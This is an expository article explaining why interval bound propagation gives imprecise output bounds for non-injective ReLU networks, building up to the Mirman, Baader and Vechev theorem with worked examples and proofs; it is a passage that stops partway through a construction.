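# Why non-injective neural networks make sound output bounds imprecise

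## Output sets, boxes and sound analysis

Neural network verification means proving that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and the set usually has infinitely many. The common method is to compute an enclosure, a simple region certain to contain every output the network can produce on the set, and then check that the whole region is acceptable. The enclosure usually also includes values that no input in the set produces, and these can prevent the proof of a true statement.

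The size of the excess depends on the network, particularly on whether it ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For boxes, the simplest enclosures, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that mapping different inputs to the same output makes some excess unavoidable under certain conditions.

### Networks, injectivity and preimages

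A feed-forward network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which takes only the previous layer's output as its input. A layer with d inputs and m outputs has an m × d matrix W of weights and a vector b of m biases. It turns the input vector x into Wx + b, an affine map (linear plus a constant), and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. One coordinate of a layer, with its row of weights and its bias, is a neuron. The last layer normally has no ReLU, as in the definition used by *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). The whole network is then a continuous function, and the input space divides into polyhedra on each of which the function is affine.

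A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The preimage of a value is the set of all inputs sent to it, so each preimage under an injective function contains at most one point. A single ReLU is not injective, since the preimage of 0 is the half-line t ≤ 0. A layer built from ReLUs can still be injective, such as the layer that sends a number x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), because subtracting the second entry from the first gives x back.

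A small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output will serve as a running example:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f(x) = a₁ − a₂

This network is not injective because it sends (1, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all to 2. The preimage of 2 is a bent line with its corner at (1, 1).

### Robustness certification as a question about sets

Let f be the network, B the set of inputs under study, and f(B) the exact set of outputs that f produces on B. Verification means checking whether f(B) lies inside an allowed set. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) puts the problem in this form, and its main example is the robustness of an image classifier, which gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. If each pixel of a correctly labelled image can change by at most ε, the possible images form a box, a product of closed intervals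 with one interval for each coordinate. The network is robust at that image if every image in the box gets the correct label. Robustness certification is the attempt to prove this, and the certified radius is the largest ε for which a given analysis succeeds.

Verifying a classifier with many scores can be reduced to bounding one number at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, subtract the true class's score from a rival class's score and check whether the difference stays below zero throughout B. Because the subtraction is linear, they merge it into the network's last layer, which gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately. With ten classes there are nine rivals, so there are nine one-output networks, each with an upper bound to prove.

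Computing f(B) exactly would settle all of these questions, and for ReLU networks it is possible in principle. If B is a box, f(B) is a finite union of polyhedra. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) gives a procedure that builds this union layer by layer, taking the possible states of the ReLUs case by case. But there can be very many cases. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of flat pieces is at most of order n^((ℓ−1)d). Froese and colleagues proved that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible algorithm, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability. They also proved that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time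 algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in an earlier, widely cited hardness proof and shows that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The hard cases do not need a contrived set of inputs either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves a hardness result for two-layer networks that holds for every input set containing an open set.

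In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) considered networks whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They proved that, under a standard assumption, finding both ends of the output range to within any additive error δ smaller than 1/2 is harder than the NP-complete problems. An error of 1/2 is achievable without examining the network, because the answer "from 1/2 to 1/2" is always close enough.

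These are worst-case results, but complete verifiers can handle many networks of practical interest. These verifiers decide the question exactly, given enough time. They also rely on enclosures, typically to discard cases that cannot contain a violation.

### Soundness, precision and spurious outputs

An analysis is sound if its result always contains the exact output set. A spurious output is a value in the computed enclosure that no input in B produces. An analysis is precise if its lower and upper output bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box. A precise analysis is also sound, because every output lies between the true minimum and maximum. A sound analysis need not be precise. For example, an analysis that always returns the set of all real numbers is sound but gives no useful information about the output.

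If a sound enclosure lies inside the allowed set, then f(B) does too, and the property holds. If part of the enclosure sticks out, there are two possible reasons. Some input in B may really violate the property, or the only offending values may be spurious, and the enclosure alone gives no way to tell which. An incomplete verifier then returns "unknown", as Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, explain, even though the property may be true. So spurious outputs can leave a true property unproved, but they never lead to the proof of a false one. (Most soundness proofs assume exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks run in floating point, and Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, exhibits certificates that fail for this reason.)

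Verification researchers treat unsound results as much worse than imprecise ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes scoring rules that give a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and a 150-point penalty for a wrong answer. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof checker Lean, has a similar asymmetry. Its checker recomputes the bounds that an outside verifier supplies. It can accept bounds looser than its own, since they are still sound, but tighter ones need a further proof.

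### Box analysis

Box analysis pushes B through the network one operation at a time and keeps only a box after each step. The result is written f#(B). Machine learning researchers usually call this method interval bound propagation (IBP). Interval arithmetic goes back at least to Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, and in 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of running programs on sets of values instead of single ones. Researchers began to apply intervals to neural network verification in 2018.

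Two rules are enough for a ReLU network. For an affine map, describe the incoming box by its centre μ and its radius r, the vector of half-widths. The outgoing box has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because a negative weight flips an interval without making it narrower. An input with half-width 0.5 and weight −1 adds 0.5 to the half-width of the result, exactly as it would with weight +1.

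The rule for ReLU uses endpoints instead. ReLU never decreases, so it sends the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Each rule gives a box that contains every possible output of its step, so the final box contains every output of the network, and the analysis is sound. Gowal and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, however many inputs the input box contains.

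In the running example, the input box is B = [0, 2] × [0, 1], with centre (1, 0.5) and radius (1, 0.5). The hidden layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases, so the new centre is (1.5, 0.5). Every entry of |W| is 1, so the new radius is (1.5, 1.5). Before the ReLUs, the first neuron has the interval [0, 3] and the second has [−1, 2]. The second neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can be negative or positive within the set analysed. After the ReLUs, the box is [0, 3] × [0, 2], with centre (1.5, 1) and radius (1.5, 1). The output layer has weights 1 and −1, which gives centre 0.5 and radius 2.5, so the computed output interval is [−2, 3].

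The true range is much smaller. On B, the sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, and the network's output equals the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, which takes exactly the values from 0 to 2. The interval has width 5 but the exact output set has width 2, and every value in the interval below 0 or above 2 is spurious.

### Two sources of excess

The box hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. The hull of f(B) lies between the exact output set and the result of box analysis:

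f(B) ⊆ box hull of f(B) ⊆ f#(B).

The shape gap is any difference between f(B) and its hull. It comes from the box shape, so no method that reports its answer as a box can avoid it. The stepwise gap is any difference between the hull and f#(B), and it comes from working step by step. In the running example, the two gaps appear in different places.

| | After the hidden layer | At the output |
|---|---|---|
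| Exact set | quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 1), (2, 0) | [0, 2] |
| Box hull | [0, 3] × [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Box analysis | [0, 3] × [0, 2] | [−2, 3] |

After the hidden layer, box analysis gives the tightest possible box, since each of its four bounds is a value that its neuron actually takes. Yet the exact set is a quadrilateral of area 3 and the box has area 6, so half of the box is spurious. At the output, the exact set is an interval, which a box can represent exactly, but the computed interval is far too wide because of spurious points in the hidden box. The bound −2 comes from the hidden pair a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2, which lies in the box but which no input in B produces, since a₁ = 0 forces x = (0, 0) and therefore a₂ = 0. The box includes this pair because each value is possible on its own. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes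 this loss of correlation between neurons as typical of the method.

For any continuous network with one output, the shape gap is zero. A box is closed, bounded and in one piece, so a continuous function takes a minimum, a maximum and every value in between on it. The exact output set is therefore a closed interval, which is its own hull. The shape gap also doesn't affect robustness certification when it uses score differences. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that a continuous classifier is robust on a box exactly when the hull of its score differences lies below zero, so perfect boxes at the output would be enough to decide robustness. They illustrate the effect of the stepwise gap with a small two-class network on the square [−1, 1]². The score difference never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but box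 analysis gives an upper bound of 0.6 and the proof fails. Most of what follows concerns the stepwise gap.

It has one more feature that the shape gap lacks. The exact output set and its hull depend only on the function f, while f#(B) depends also on the encoding, the particular network that computes f. On the same box B, a different pair of hidden neurons gives the same function:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

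Box analysis now gives [0, 2] for the first term and [0, 1] for the second, so the output lies in [−1, 2]. The upper bound has become exact, and the lower bound has improved from −2 to −1. The two networks agree on every input in B, so on B neither output falls below −1, but box analysis can prove this only for the second network.

If box analysis is imprecise for one network, it might therefore still be more precise for another network that encodes the same function. Proving that it cannot be precise for a function requires ruling out every encoding. To make such a proof easier, Mirman and colleagues build networks from a short list of elementary operations (copying a value, adding two values, multiplying by a constant, applying a ReLU and so on) and give one interval rule for each, so that a proof can treat networks of any shape one operation at a time.

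## Where the spurious outputs arise inside a network

Mirman and colleagues use five elementary operations: copying a value, replacing it with a constant, multiplying it by a nonzero constant, applying a ReLU and adding two values. Two further rules only connect smaller networks, either one after the other or side by side on separate inputs. Every feed-forward network can be rewritten using these operations and rules without changing the result of box analysis, so it is possible to look for lost precision one operation at a time.

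### The elementary operations on a box

| Operation | Input box | True outputs | Box analysis | Injective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with a constant κ | [l, u] | {κ} | {κ} | no |
| Multiply by κ > 0 | [l, u] | [κl, κu] | [κl, κu] | yes |
| Apply a ReLU | [l, u] | [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)] | [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)] | no |
| Add | [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] | no |
| Copy | [l, u] | the pairs (x, x) with x in [l, u] | [l, u] × [l, u] | yes |

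A negative κ swaps the two ends of the interval. Addition is exact because the two inputs vary independently within a box, so their sum can reach its lower bound, its upper bound and every value in between. Running two networks side by side on separate inputs loses no precision for the same reason. Running one after the other loses no precision if the first gives its exact output set, because every point in the box passed to the second is then a possible value.

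Copying is the only operation that differs. When an input from [−1, 1] is copied, the true outputs form a diagonal line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but box analysis returns the whole square, including points such as (1, −1), where the two copies disagree. No rule for boxes can do better, because the square is the smallest box that contains the diagonal. Copying therefore creates a shape gap, and a later operation that combines the two copies can turn it into a stepwise gap.

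A non-injective operation does not cause imprecision by itself. ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to 0, and addition maps both (0, 2) and (1, 1) to 2, yet both operations are exact on every box. Replacing a value with a constant is also exact, even though it destroys all information about the value. The imprecision comes from copying, yet copying is injective because either copy gives x back. Non-injectivity and imprecision are connected only in networks that combine several operations.

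An ordinary fully connected layer with m neurons copies each input m times, multiplies each copy by a weight and adds up the results for each neuron. Adding a bias also requires a copy, because the list has no operation that produces a number without an input. The network copies a value, replaces one copy with the bias and adds it to the other copy. This loses no precision, because after the replacement the box contains only pairs that can occur. Copying can make the bounds imprecise only if both copies still depend on x when the network combines them.

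### The absolute value on [−1, 1]

The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a small example of a harmful copy. It is not injective, since x and −x have the same absolute value. On the interval [−1, 1], box analysis goes through four steps:

1. Copying x gives the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].
2. Multiplying the second copy by −1 leaves the square unchanged.
3. Applying the two ReLUs gives [0, 1] × [0, 1].
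4. Adding gives [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. The bound 2 comes from the pair in which both ReLUs output 1. No input produces this pair, because the first ReLU outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. The two ReLUs are never both positive, so the true pairs lie along two edges of the unit square, from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the two outputs never sum to more than 1. Box analysis includes the whole square, and the pairs beyond the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) produce the spurious outputs above 1.

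On any interval [l, u] that has zero in its interior, the computed upper bound is u + |l|, while the true maximum is the larger of u and |l|. The excess is the smaller of the two. On a symmetric interval the bound is twice the true maximum, however short the interval is. On an interval that lies entirely on one side of zero, one ReLU always outputs 0 and the result is exact. (Relaxations that keep track of how each ReLU's output depends on x can recover the correct upper bound on [−1, 1].)

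### Why a function that changes direction needs opposing copies

Any ReLU network that computes |x| has to copy x and later combine copies that both still depend on x. Multiplying by a constant, adding a bias and applying a ReLU each preserve or reverse the order of their inputs, though they can make different values equal. A chain of these operations on one variable therefore either never falls or never rises, so it cannot compute |x|, which falls and then rises.

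Spurious outputs arise only if the copies also move in opposite directions. If every copy rises with x, so does the sum, and box analysis gives exact bounds. For example, x + ReLU(x) uses x twice, and on [−1, 1] box analysis gives [−1, 1] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. Both bounds are exact because both terms are smallest at x = −1 and largest at x = 1. In the network for |x|, by contrast, one term is largest at x = 1 and the other at x = −1.

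For a network f with one input, one hidden layer and one output, a short argument shows that the loss is unavoidable. Each hidden neuron contributes a term to the output that either never falls or never rises as x grows. Let g be the sum of the terms that never fall, and let h be the sum of the rest, including the output bias. On an interval [l, u], box analysis gives

lower bound g(l) + h(u) and upper bound g(u) + h(l).

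Suppose the lower bound is exact, so that f takes this value at some point p in the interval. Since g(p) is at least g(l) and h(p) is at least h(u), both must be equalities. So g is constant from l to p, and h is constant from p to u. To the left of p only h can change, so f never rises there. To the right of p only g can change, so f never falls there. A function that rises and then falls within the interval does not have this shape, so its computed lower bound is too low. By the mirror-image argument, the computed upper bound is too high for functions like |x|, which fall and then rise.

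A deeper network can avoid the error on one chosen interval. The network

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

equals |x| on [−1, 1]. Box analysis gives exactly [0, 1] there, because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible sums above 1. But on [−0.5, 0.5] it still gives [0, 1], where the true range is [0, 0.5]. So this network is not precise either, since precision requires correct bounds on every input box.

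The argument also depends on the activation function. If the absolute value is an elementary operation with its own interval rule, that rule maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1] in one step and no copy is needed. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not carry over in the same form to non-monotonic activations like this one. In their preliminary experiments, though, replacing ReLU with such functions made networks no easier to train or to prove correct.

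### The dependency problem and the single-use rule

Numerical analysts call this kind of loss the dependency problem, and it is much older than neural network verification. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, define it as the inability of interval arithmetic to identify different occurrences of the same variable. *InTAct* (2025), which uses intervals to train a network on a series of tasks, gives a simple example. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] as if they were the ranges of two unrelated variables and gets [−1, 1].

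The problem cannot arise if no variable occurs twice, because interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of the expression, as Moore proved in 1966. *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals* (Walster, 2001) lists the remaining conditions: the expression must use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, involve only finite real numbers, and never divide by zero. ReLU is not one of these operations, but the table above shows that the same rule holds for ReLU networks. Without copies, any two values that are added together come from separate inputs, so they vary independently and every pair in their box occurs.

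The rule concerns how an expression is written, so equivalent expressions can get different bounds, as can different encodings of a network. The course note *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives the example of x·x − 2x + 1 on [1, 2], for which interval arithmetic gives [−2, 3]. Writing the same function as (x − 1)², with squaring as a single operation, gives the correct range, [0, 1]. Simplifying an expression can also make the bounds worse. If a and b both lie in [10, 20], interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [1/3, 2/3], for 1/(1 + a/b), which uses each variable once. The equivalent b/(a + b) saves a division but uses b twice, which widens the result to [1/4, 1].

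Such differences can decide whether a proof succeeds. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, wanted to prove that the trajectories of a system under a neural network's control converge towards each other. The proof requires that a certain expression is never positive. In a one-dimensional illustration, they evaluated two equivalent forms of it on the same intervals. The expanded form, which repeats variables more often, gives [−5.75, 1.5], which includes positive values and so can't establish this. The factored form gives [−5, 0], which proves that the expression is never positive on those intervals.

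Each first-layer neuron satisfies the single-use rule, since its weighted sum contains each input once. Box analysis therefore finds its exact range, as in the running example. Second-layer neurons usually violate the rule, because the first-layer neurons that feed them take the same inputs. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) gives a small ReLU network in which the computed upper bound of 5 would require one neuron to equal 5 while another equals 6, and no permitted input produces both values.

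Szász and Bánhelyi also compared box analysis with a method that records each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs, adding a new variable for each unstable ReLU. With this method, two uses of the same input can cancel. For input intervals of width 0.02, the average output width fell from 4.70 to 0.62 in a network with three layers of 50 neurons, and from 1,088.51 to 1.20 in one with four layers of 1,024 neurons. Most of the box width in these networks was therefore spurious, and much of it came from treating dependent values as independent.

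### Injective maps and the wrapping effect

Box analysis can also lose precision when every layer is injective. Take the linear layer

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

on the square [−1, 1]². The layer is injective, since half the sum of the outputs gives x₁ and half their difference gives x₂. It sends the square to a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has area 8. Each output on its own ranges over exactly [−2, 2], so box analysis returns a square of area 16, and half of it is spurious.

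Suppose a second layer undoes the first, so that the network returns its input unchanged. For the first coordinate, box analysis adds [−2, 2] to [−2, 2] and halves the result, which gives [−2, 2], although the true range is [−1, 1]. The upper bound of 2 comes from the corner y₁ = y₂ = 2, which only the input (2, 0) can produce, and that input lies outside the original square. Each additional pair of layers doubles the bounds again. After ten pairs, the computed upper bound is 1,024 for a coordinate that never exceeds 1.

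The loss has a simple formula when two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ have no activation between them. If the input box has radius r, then

- box analysis gives radius |W₂| |W₁| r;
- the smallest correct box has radius |W₂W₁| r.

Positive and negative weights can cancel before the absolute values are taken in the second expression, but not in the first. In the example, W₂W₁ is the identity matrix, while every entry of |W₂| |W₁| is 1, which accounts for the doubling. If all the weights are nonnegative, nothing can cancel and the two radii agree. As with |x|, the imprecision comes from combining terms that change in opposite directions as the same input varies.

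Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove a version of this formula for systems that update a state step by step, and give an example in which the error grows without limit. The state is a pair of numbers. Each step multiplies it by an invertible matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), then adds the same number, of size at most ε/2, to both coordinates. The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by about 15%, so a state that starts at zero stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But box analysis multiplies the radius by 1.2 at each step, because the absolute values of the entries in each row sum to 1.2. After t steps the radius of the box is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 13ε at step 10 and more than 22,000ε at step 50.

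This is the wrapping effect, which Moore first observed in 1965 in interval methods for differential equations. Each step encloses a set of another shape in a box, the next step starts from that larger box, and the excess can grow with each step. Neher and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rotated square, a scaled version of the diamond, and state that the excess area does not result from dependency. In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) instead counts wrapping as a special form of dependence that comes from long sequences of nested operations on a few variables.

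The disagreement is largely about whether to consider a single layer or the whole network. Within the layer that produces the diamond, each output uses each input once, so its bounds are exact and only the shape of the joint set is wrong. But the two-layer network computes its first coordinate as ((x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂))/2, which uses both inputs twice. Neumaier's view is more useful for networks because both effects begin with copying.

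Verification papers use "dependency" and "wrapping" for much the same thing. Szász and Bánhelyi attribute the looseness of interval bounds mainly to dependency. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* attributes the growth of the boxes with depth to wrapping, but explains wrapping by the relations among neurons that boxes ignore. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, also blame wrapping, and one of their examples confirms that interval bounds can be loose even for an invertible network. The network has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and is invertible on its input square. Interval arithmetic on the whole square gives an enclosure too loose to prove that the outputs stay in the safe region, and the proof succeeds only after they divide the inputs into smaller pieces.

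An injective function can therefore have an imprecise encoding, but it may also have a precise one. Multiplying the matrices of the two layers that undo each other gives a single layer that passes each coordinate through once, which makes box analysis precise. The theorem of Mirman and colleagues implies that no change of encoding can make box analysis precise for |x|.

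## The theorem that non-invertibility induces interval imprecision

Splitting the output into rising and falling terms gives a proof for networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, later ReLUs can cut off impossible values that arose in earlier layers, so a proof for all networks has to work differently. Mirman and colleagues prove Theorem 5.10 of their 2021 preprint by following box analysis backwards from the output to the input, through whatever operations the network contains. In 2022 they published a later version in a journal, with the new title *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, and its abstract presents this theorem as the main result.

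### The statement

Let f be a ReLU network with any number of inputs and outputs. Let N be a non-empty set of inputs that f sends to a single value y, and let N be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Then

some box M in the relative interior of N's box hull has y in f#(M).

N does not have to be the whole preimage of y. Two points are enough.

The relative interior of a box is the box with both endpoints removed from every side of positive length. Sides that are single points stay unchanged. For example, the relative interior of the flat box [−1, 1] × {0} in the plane is the segment (−1, 1) × {0}. The box's ordinary interior is empty, because every point in the box has neighbours just above and below that lie outside it. A box is "strictly inside" another if it lies in the other's relative interior.

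The theorem is nontrivial because M must lie strictly inside the hull. If M could be the whole hull, the result would follow directly from the soundness of box analysis, since the hull contains N and the inputs in N produce y. The theorem shows that box analysis still includes y in its output bounds after the box has shrunk away from the edges of the hull.

The relative interior is necessary because flat boxes are common inside networks. A layer's box is flat if one of its neurons outputs 0 on every input under study, or if it includes a bias, which is treated as a coordinate with one fixed value. With ordinary interiors, no box would be strictly inside a flat one, so the proof would fail at the first neuron that always outputs 0. However, some natural rules do not hold for relative interiors. For example, the single point {1} is strictly inside the box {1}, which is contained in [0, 1],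 but {1} is not strictly inside [0, 1]. The proof therefore has to treat single points separately in several places.

Whether y is spurious on M depends on the function. If f has one output and never takes the value y strictly inside the hull of N, then y is spurious on M. The true outputs on M form a closed interval, so y lies above their maximum or below their minimum, and one of the computed bounds is loose. If f does take the value y strictly inside the hull, the analysis may be exact on M. For instance, a single ReLU sends −2 and −1 to 0, but it also sends −1.5 to 0, so M can be the point −1.5, where the analysis is exact.

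### Every network for the absolute value

The function |x| equals 1 at −1 and 1 and is less than 1 between them. For N = {−1, 1} and y = 1, the theorem gives an interval [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, on which the computed upper bound for |x| is at least 1. The true maximum on that interval is the larger of |a| and |b|, which is less than 1.

For the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), M can be [−1/2, 1/2], where box analysis gives [0, 1] though the true outputs stop at 1/2.

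The argument for [a, b] does not depend on how the network computes |x|. It holds for every ReLU network that agrees with |x| on [−1, 1], whatever its depth, width and weights, and whether its layers are fully connected, convolutional or residual (with links that bypass some layers). So no redesign of the network can make box analysis precise for |x|. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite the theorem in this form in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

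The box M can change with the encoding. An encoding can be exact on one chosen interval, such as [−1, 1], but not on a smaller one, as with the deeper network for |x|. An engineer can find a box on which a given network fails, but may still be able to build a network that is exact on a box chosen in advance.

For any t > 0, the same reasoning with N = {−t, t} and y = t gives an imprecise interval between −t and t. Every encoding of |x| therefore has imprecise boxes inside every interval around zero. The theorem does not give a minimum size for the error, and M may be almost as large as the hull.

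### The covering lemma

Most of the work in the proof goes into Lemma 5.9. Let X be a non-empty compact set of inputs, and let Y be a box strictly inside the hull of f(X). Then some box X′ strictly inside the hull of X satisfies

Y ⊆ f#(X′).

The hull of f(X) can include many values that no input produces. According to the lemma, box analysis is loose enough to cover any box strictly inside that hull, even when its input box is strictly inside the hull of the inputs.

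The proof is by induction on the number of elementary operations in the network. It uses the fact that enlarging the input box never shrinks the result of box analysis.

**Composition.** Suppose f first applies a network h and then a network g, and the lemma already holds for both. The set h(X) is compact because h is continuous. Apply the lemma to g with h(X) as the input set. This gives a box H strictly inside the hull of h(X), with Y ⊆ g#(H). Now apply the lemma to h, with H as the box to cover. This gives a box X′ strictly inside the hull of X, with H ⊆ h#(X′). Then

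Y ⊆ g#(H) ⊆ g#(h#(X′)) = f#(X′).

**ReLU.** Let [l, u] be the hull of X. If u ≤ 0, every output is 0, so Y can only be {0}, and X′ can be the midpoint of [l, u]. If l = u, X′ can be the single point in X. Otherwise u > 0 and l < u, and the hull of the outputs is [ReLU(l), u]. Since Y is strictly inside this interval, its values are positive and lie strictly between l and u. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so X′ can be Y.

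**Addition.** Let the hull of X be [a₁, b₁] × [a₂, b₂]. If every point of X has the same sum s, then Y = {s}, and X′ can be the centre of the hull. Each point's second coordinate is s minus its first, so a₂ = s − b₁ and b₂ = s − a₁, and the two midpoints add up to s.

If the sums differ, Y is an interval [p, q] with

a₁ + a₂ < p ≤ q < b₁ + b₂.

The sum of the coordinates rises steadily from a₁ + a₂ to b₁ + b₂ along the diagonal of the hull from (a₁, a₂) to (b₁, b₂), so it equals p at one point and q at the same point or a later one. The box X′ with these two points as its lower and upper corners is strictly inside the hull, and box analysis of X′ gives exactly the interval [p, q].

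When the operation copies x to (x, x), Y is a product Y₁ × Y₂, and both factors are strictly inside the hull of X. The smallest box X′ that contains both Y₁ and Y₂ is also strictly inside the hull of X. Box analysis maps X′ to X′ × X′, which contains Y₁ × Y₂.

The remaining operations are easier. For multiplication by a constant, we divide Y by the constant. For replacement with a constant, we use the centre of the hull. For two networks side by side on separate inputs, we apply the lemma to each and take the product of the two boxes.

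Copying is the only elementary operation for which X′ may have to produce spurious points. For example, to cover the single pair (1/2, −1/2), X′ must contain the whole interval [−1/2, 1/2].

### From the lemma to the theorem

The proof of the theorem is another induction over the same operations. In the elementary cases, the box M is just a single point.

If f is a ReLU and y > 0, only y maps to y, so N = {y} and M = N. If y = 0, every point of N is zero or negative, so the midpoint of the hull of N is too, and ReLU maps it to 0.

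If f is addition, N lies on the line where the coordinates add up to y. As in the lemma, the centre of the hull is also on that line, so M can be the centre. Copying and multiplication by a nonzero constant are injective, so N contains only one point, and M is that point. If f replaces its input with a constant, M can be any point. For two networks side by side, the product of their two boxes is again enough.

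Composition brings in the lemma. Suppose f applies h and then g. All the points of h(N) go to y under g. By the induction hypothesis for g, there is a box M′ strictly inside the hull of h(N), with y ∈ g#(M′). The lemma, applied to h, gives a box M strictly inside the hull of N, with M′ ⊆ h#(M). Therefore

y ∈ g#(M′) ⊆ g#(h#(M)) = f#(M),

which completes the proof.

The proof also gives a way to find M. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with N = {−1, 1} and y = 1, the method works backwards as follows.

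| Stage | Points reached from N | Box hull | Box that the proof selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the ReLUs | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | [0, 1] × [0, 1] | the point (1/2, 1/2) |
| Before the ReLUs | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] | the point (1/2, 1/2) |
| After copying | (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] | the point (1/2, −1/2) |
| Input | −1 and 1 | [−1, 1] | the interval [−1/2, 1/2] |

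The two ReLU outputs add up to 1 at the centre of the unit square, where both are 1/2. Each ReLU outputs 1/2 only when its input is 1/2. Because the second branch negates x, one copy of x must be 1/2 and the other −1/2. No single x satisfies both conditions, but box analysis does not track that the copies are equal, so it allows both conditions to hold at once on the interval [−1/2, 1/2].

The table also shows why the proof needs both non-injectivity and copying. The two points of N give different pairs after the ReLUs, but both pairs have the same sum. The centre of the pairs' hull also has that sum, but a box contains it only if the box no longer tracks how the copies are related.

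### Three points that no ReLU network can fully certify

Corollary 5.12 applies the theorem to classifying three points, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. The network has one output, and its sign is the predicted label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1 around each point. It can't be robust at radius 1 or more, because the intervals around differently labelled points then meet at −1 and 1.

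No ReLU network has a box proof of robustness at all those radii. Suppose a network f did. Then f is positive between −1 and 1, and negative just to the left of −1 and just to the right of 1. By continuity, f(−1) = f(1) = 0. The theorem, with N = {−1, 1} and y = 0, gives an interval [a, b] strictly inside [−1, 1] whose computed output interval contains 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, so ε < 1. The interval [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], so its computed output interval also contains 0. But a box proof at radius ε requires every value in that output interval to be positive, which is a contradiction.

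The network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x| and gives all three points their correct labels. At 0 it is positive exactly when |x| < 1, so its true robustness radius is 1. On [−ε, ε], box analysis gives each ReLU the interval [0, ε], and the output the interval [1 − 2ε, 1]. The true minimum is 1 − ε. The computed lower bound is positive only for ε below 1/2, so the certified radius is 1/2, half the true one.

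Box analysis loses no precision at the two outer points. On [2 − ε, 2 + ε] with ε below 1, the second ReLU always outputs 0, and the analysis gives the exact interval [−1 − ε, −1 + ε]. This interval is entirely negative, so the proof succeeds for every such ε. The same holds at −2. Precision is lost only at 0, where the function rises and then falls.

Robust networks for such data always exist, even if box analysis cannot fully prove their robustness. Proposition 5.13 constructs one for any finite set of distinct numbers with labels −1 and +1. Let δ be the smallest distance between two of the points. Around each point xᵢ, three ReLUs form a tent-shaped function

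tᵢ(x) = ReLU((x − xᵢ + δ)/δ) − ReLU(2(x − xᵢ)/δ) + ReLU((x − xᵢ − δ)/δ).

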